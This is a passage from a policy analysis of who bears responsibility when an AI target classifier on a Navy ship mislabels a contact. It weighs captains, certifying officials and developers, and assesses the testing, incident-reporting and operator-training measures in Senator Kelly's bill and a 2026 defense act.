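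The TAO directs the ship's weapons. If somebody had told the TAO that the helicopter was due back, the TAO clearly should have suspended the rule for its return. It is less clear whether a TAO who relies on a label from a tested system has used appropriate care. A court or an admiral would probably look at what the TAO knew about the classifier, such as whether it had mislabeled helicopters before.

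Navy Regulations make a captain's responsibility for the ship absolute, so the captain must answer for any shot it fires, but is not always at fault. Crowe found no culpable conduct aboard *Vincennes*, while investigators called the decision of *Gettysburg*'s captain unreasonable. With a learned model, fault would depend on factors such as whether the captain had seen test results for the new version and whether the rule stayed active longer than the attack required.

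The present rules are much vaguer about the certifying body. The three senior officials never had to approve this system because it only defends a crewed ship. Different offices may have tested the classifier, approved the update and certified the crew's training. Even if each office did its part properly, no one may have certified the classifier, the captain's rule and a one-sailor watch together. Kelly's bill would require one official to certify some weapons, but it sets no penalty if that official is wrong. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability.

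**The developer.** The military ethicist Jovana Davidovic told Small Wars Journal that developers are responsible for what their AI does, and that their choices shape the results more as a system becomes more autonomous. The directive's AI principles hold Pentagon personnel responsible for both developing and using AI, but don't mention a supplier's employees. The supplier would presumably have to meet its contract and might lose the next one.

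In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US federal appeals court dismissed lawsuits by families of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655, including their claims against companies that had helped build the Aegis combat system. The US government later agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability, so the payment did not settle who was at fault for the deaths.

People outside this chain of five might also have caused the shot. In the war with Iran, a missile strike on a school killed 175 people. The technology scholar Kevin Baker blames old information in Maven, an AI targeting system. The school had once been part of a military compound, but by 2016 it no longer was. On a ship, the equivalent might be an out-of-date list of friendly helicopters. The person who should have updated it may be ashore and may never hear that a sailor relied on it.

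### Which measures would help the sailor

A sailor can learn from a rule that names a responsible officer whom investigators will question, but not whether the label on the screen is right. The rule can still help indirectly, because a captain who expects to answer for an AI has a strong reason to demand good tests before activating it, and an official who must sign a certificate has a reason to read the results. The word "ultimate" in Kelly's bill adds little to these incentives, since the captain already has that responsibility.

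His bill's testing requirements could help more. The bill calls for retesting after any significant software update or change in the operating environment, but only for weapons that need its certification. A sailor was supervising the classifier that mislabeled the helicopter, so the bill probably wouldn't have required a retest. That would leave only the directive's own tests after software changes. Within 18 months, the testing office would also have to publish standards for the AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. A sailor could use a result such as "watchstanders caught 14 of 20 wrong labels at night."

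The repository could be the most useful measure for rare errors. If an AI wrongly selects one harmless contact in a million as a target, as in the earlier example, about 70 percent of crews would finish a deployment without seeing the error. Among ten ships, there is about a 97 percent chance that at least one crew would see it. Kelly's version would include wrong selections even when nobody fired, so it could have included the false alarm on the carrier off Virginia if the AI's label was inconsistent with the commander's intent.

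How much the repository helps would depend on how quickly crews report and whether their reports include the number of contacts. Every ship with the same version has the same fault at the same time, and a briefing to Congress every six months will not warn the other crews soon enough. The number of contacts is needed to judge the errors, since four in 3.6 million contacts would be encouraging for many tasks, whereas four in 3,600 would be terrible. Kelly's bill would let operators report concerns without fear of reprisal, which matters because a sailor who expects blame for a near miss is likely to keep quiet about it.

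Practice would help as well. Kelly's bill would test operators regularly on identifying targets by hand and retrain them when the software changes. A separate provision in the Senate committee's draft, by Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton, would have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes essential fighting skills. The 2026 defense act may already lead to some practice, because it set up a task force to promote isolated computing environments where personnel with little technical skill can try out AI safely. A sailor could use one to find out what causes an assistant to make mistakes, as long as the environment ran the same version as the ship.

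The 2026 act also orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but only those with at least 500 users a year. If a dozen watchstanders on each destroyer used the AI, it would have to be on 42 destroyers to meet that threshold. The first few ships, whose crews know least about the system, could therefore be using it without that assessment.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes that companies show how robust and explainable their AI is before they win a contract. They would also publish its training data, known failures and suitable uses in a standard form. A watch supervisor could turn the list of known failures into a training drill. The group also wants a human to have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Four such decisions would take at least 20 seconds, but the fast missile discussed earlier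 left people only 12. The group would exempt time-critical defenses for this reason, so on a destroyer the rule would mostly apply to slower contacts, which usually give the crew minutes to decide already.
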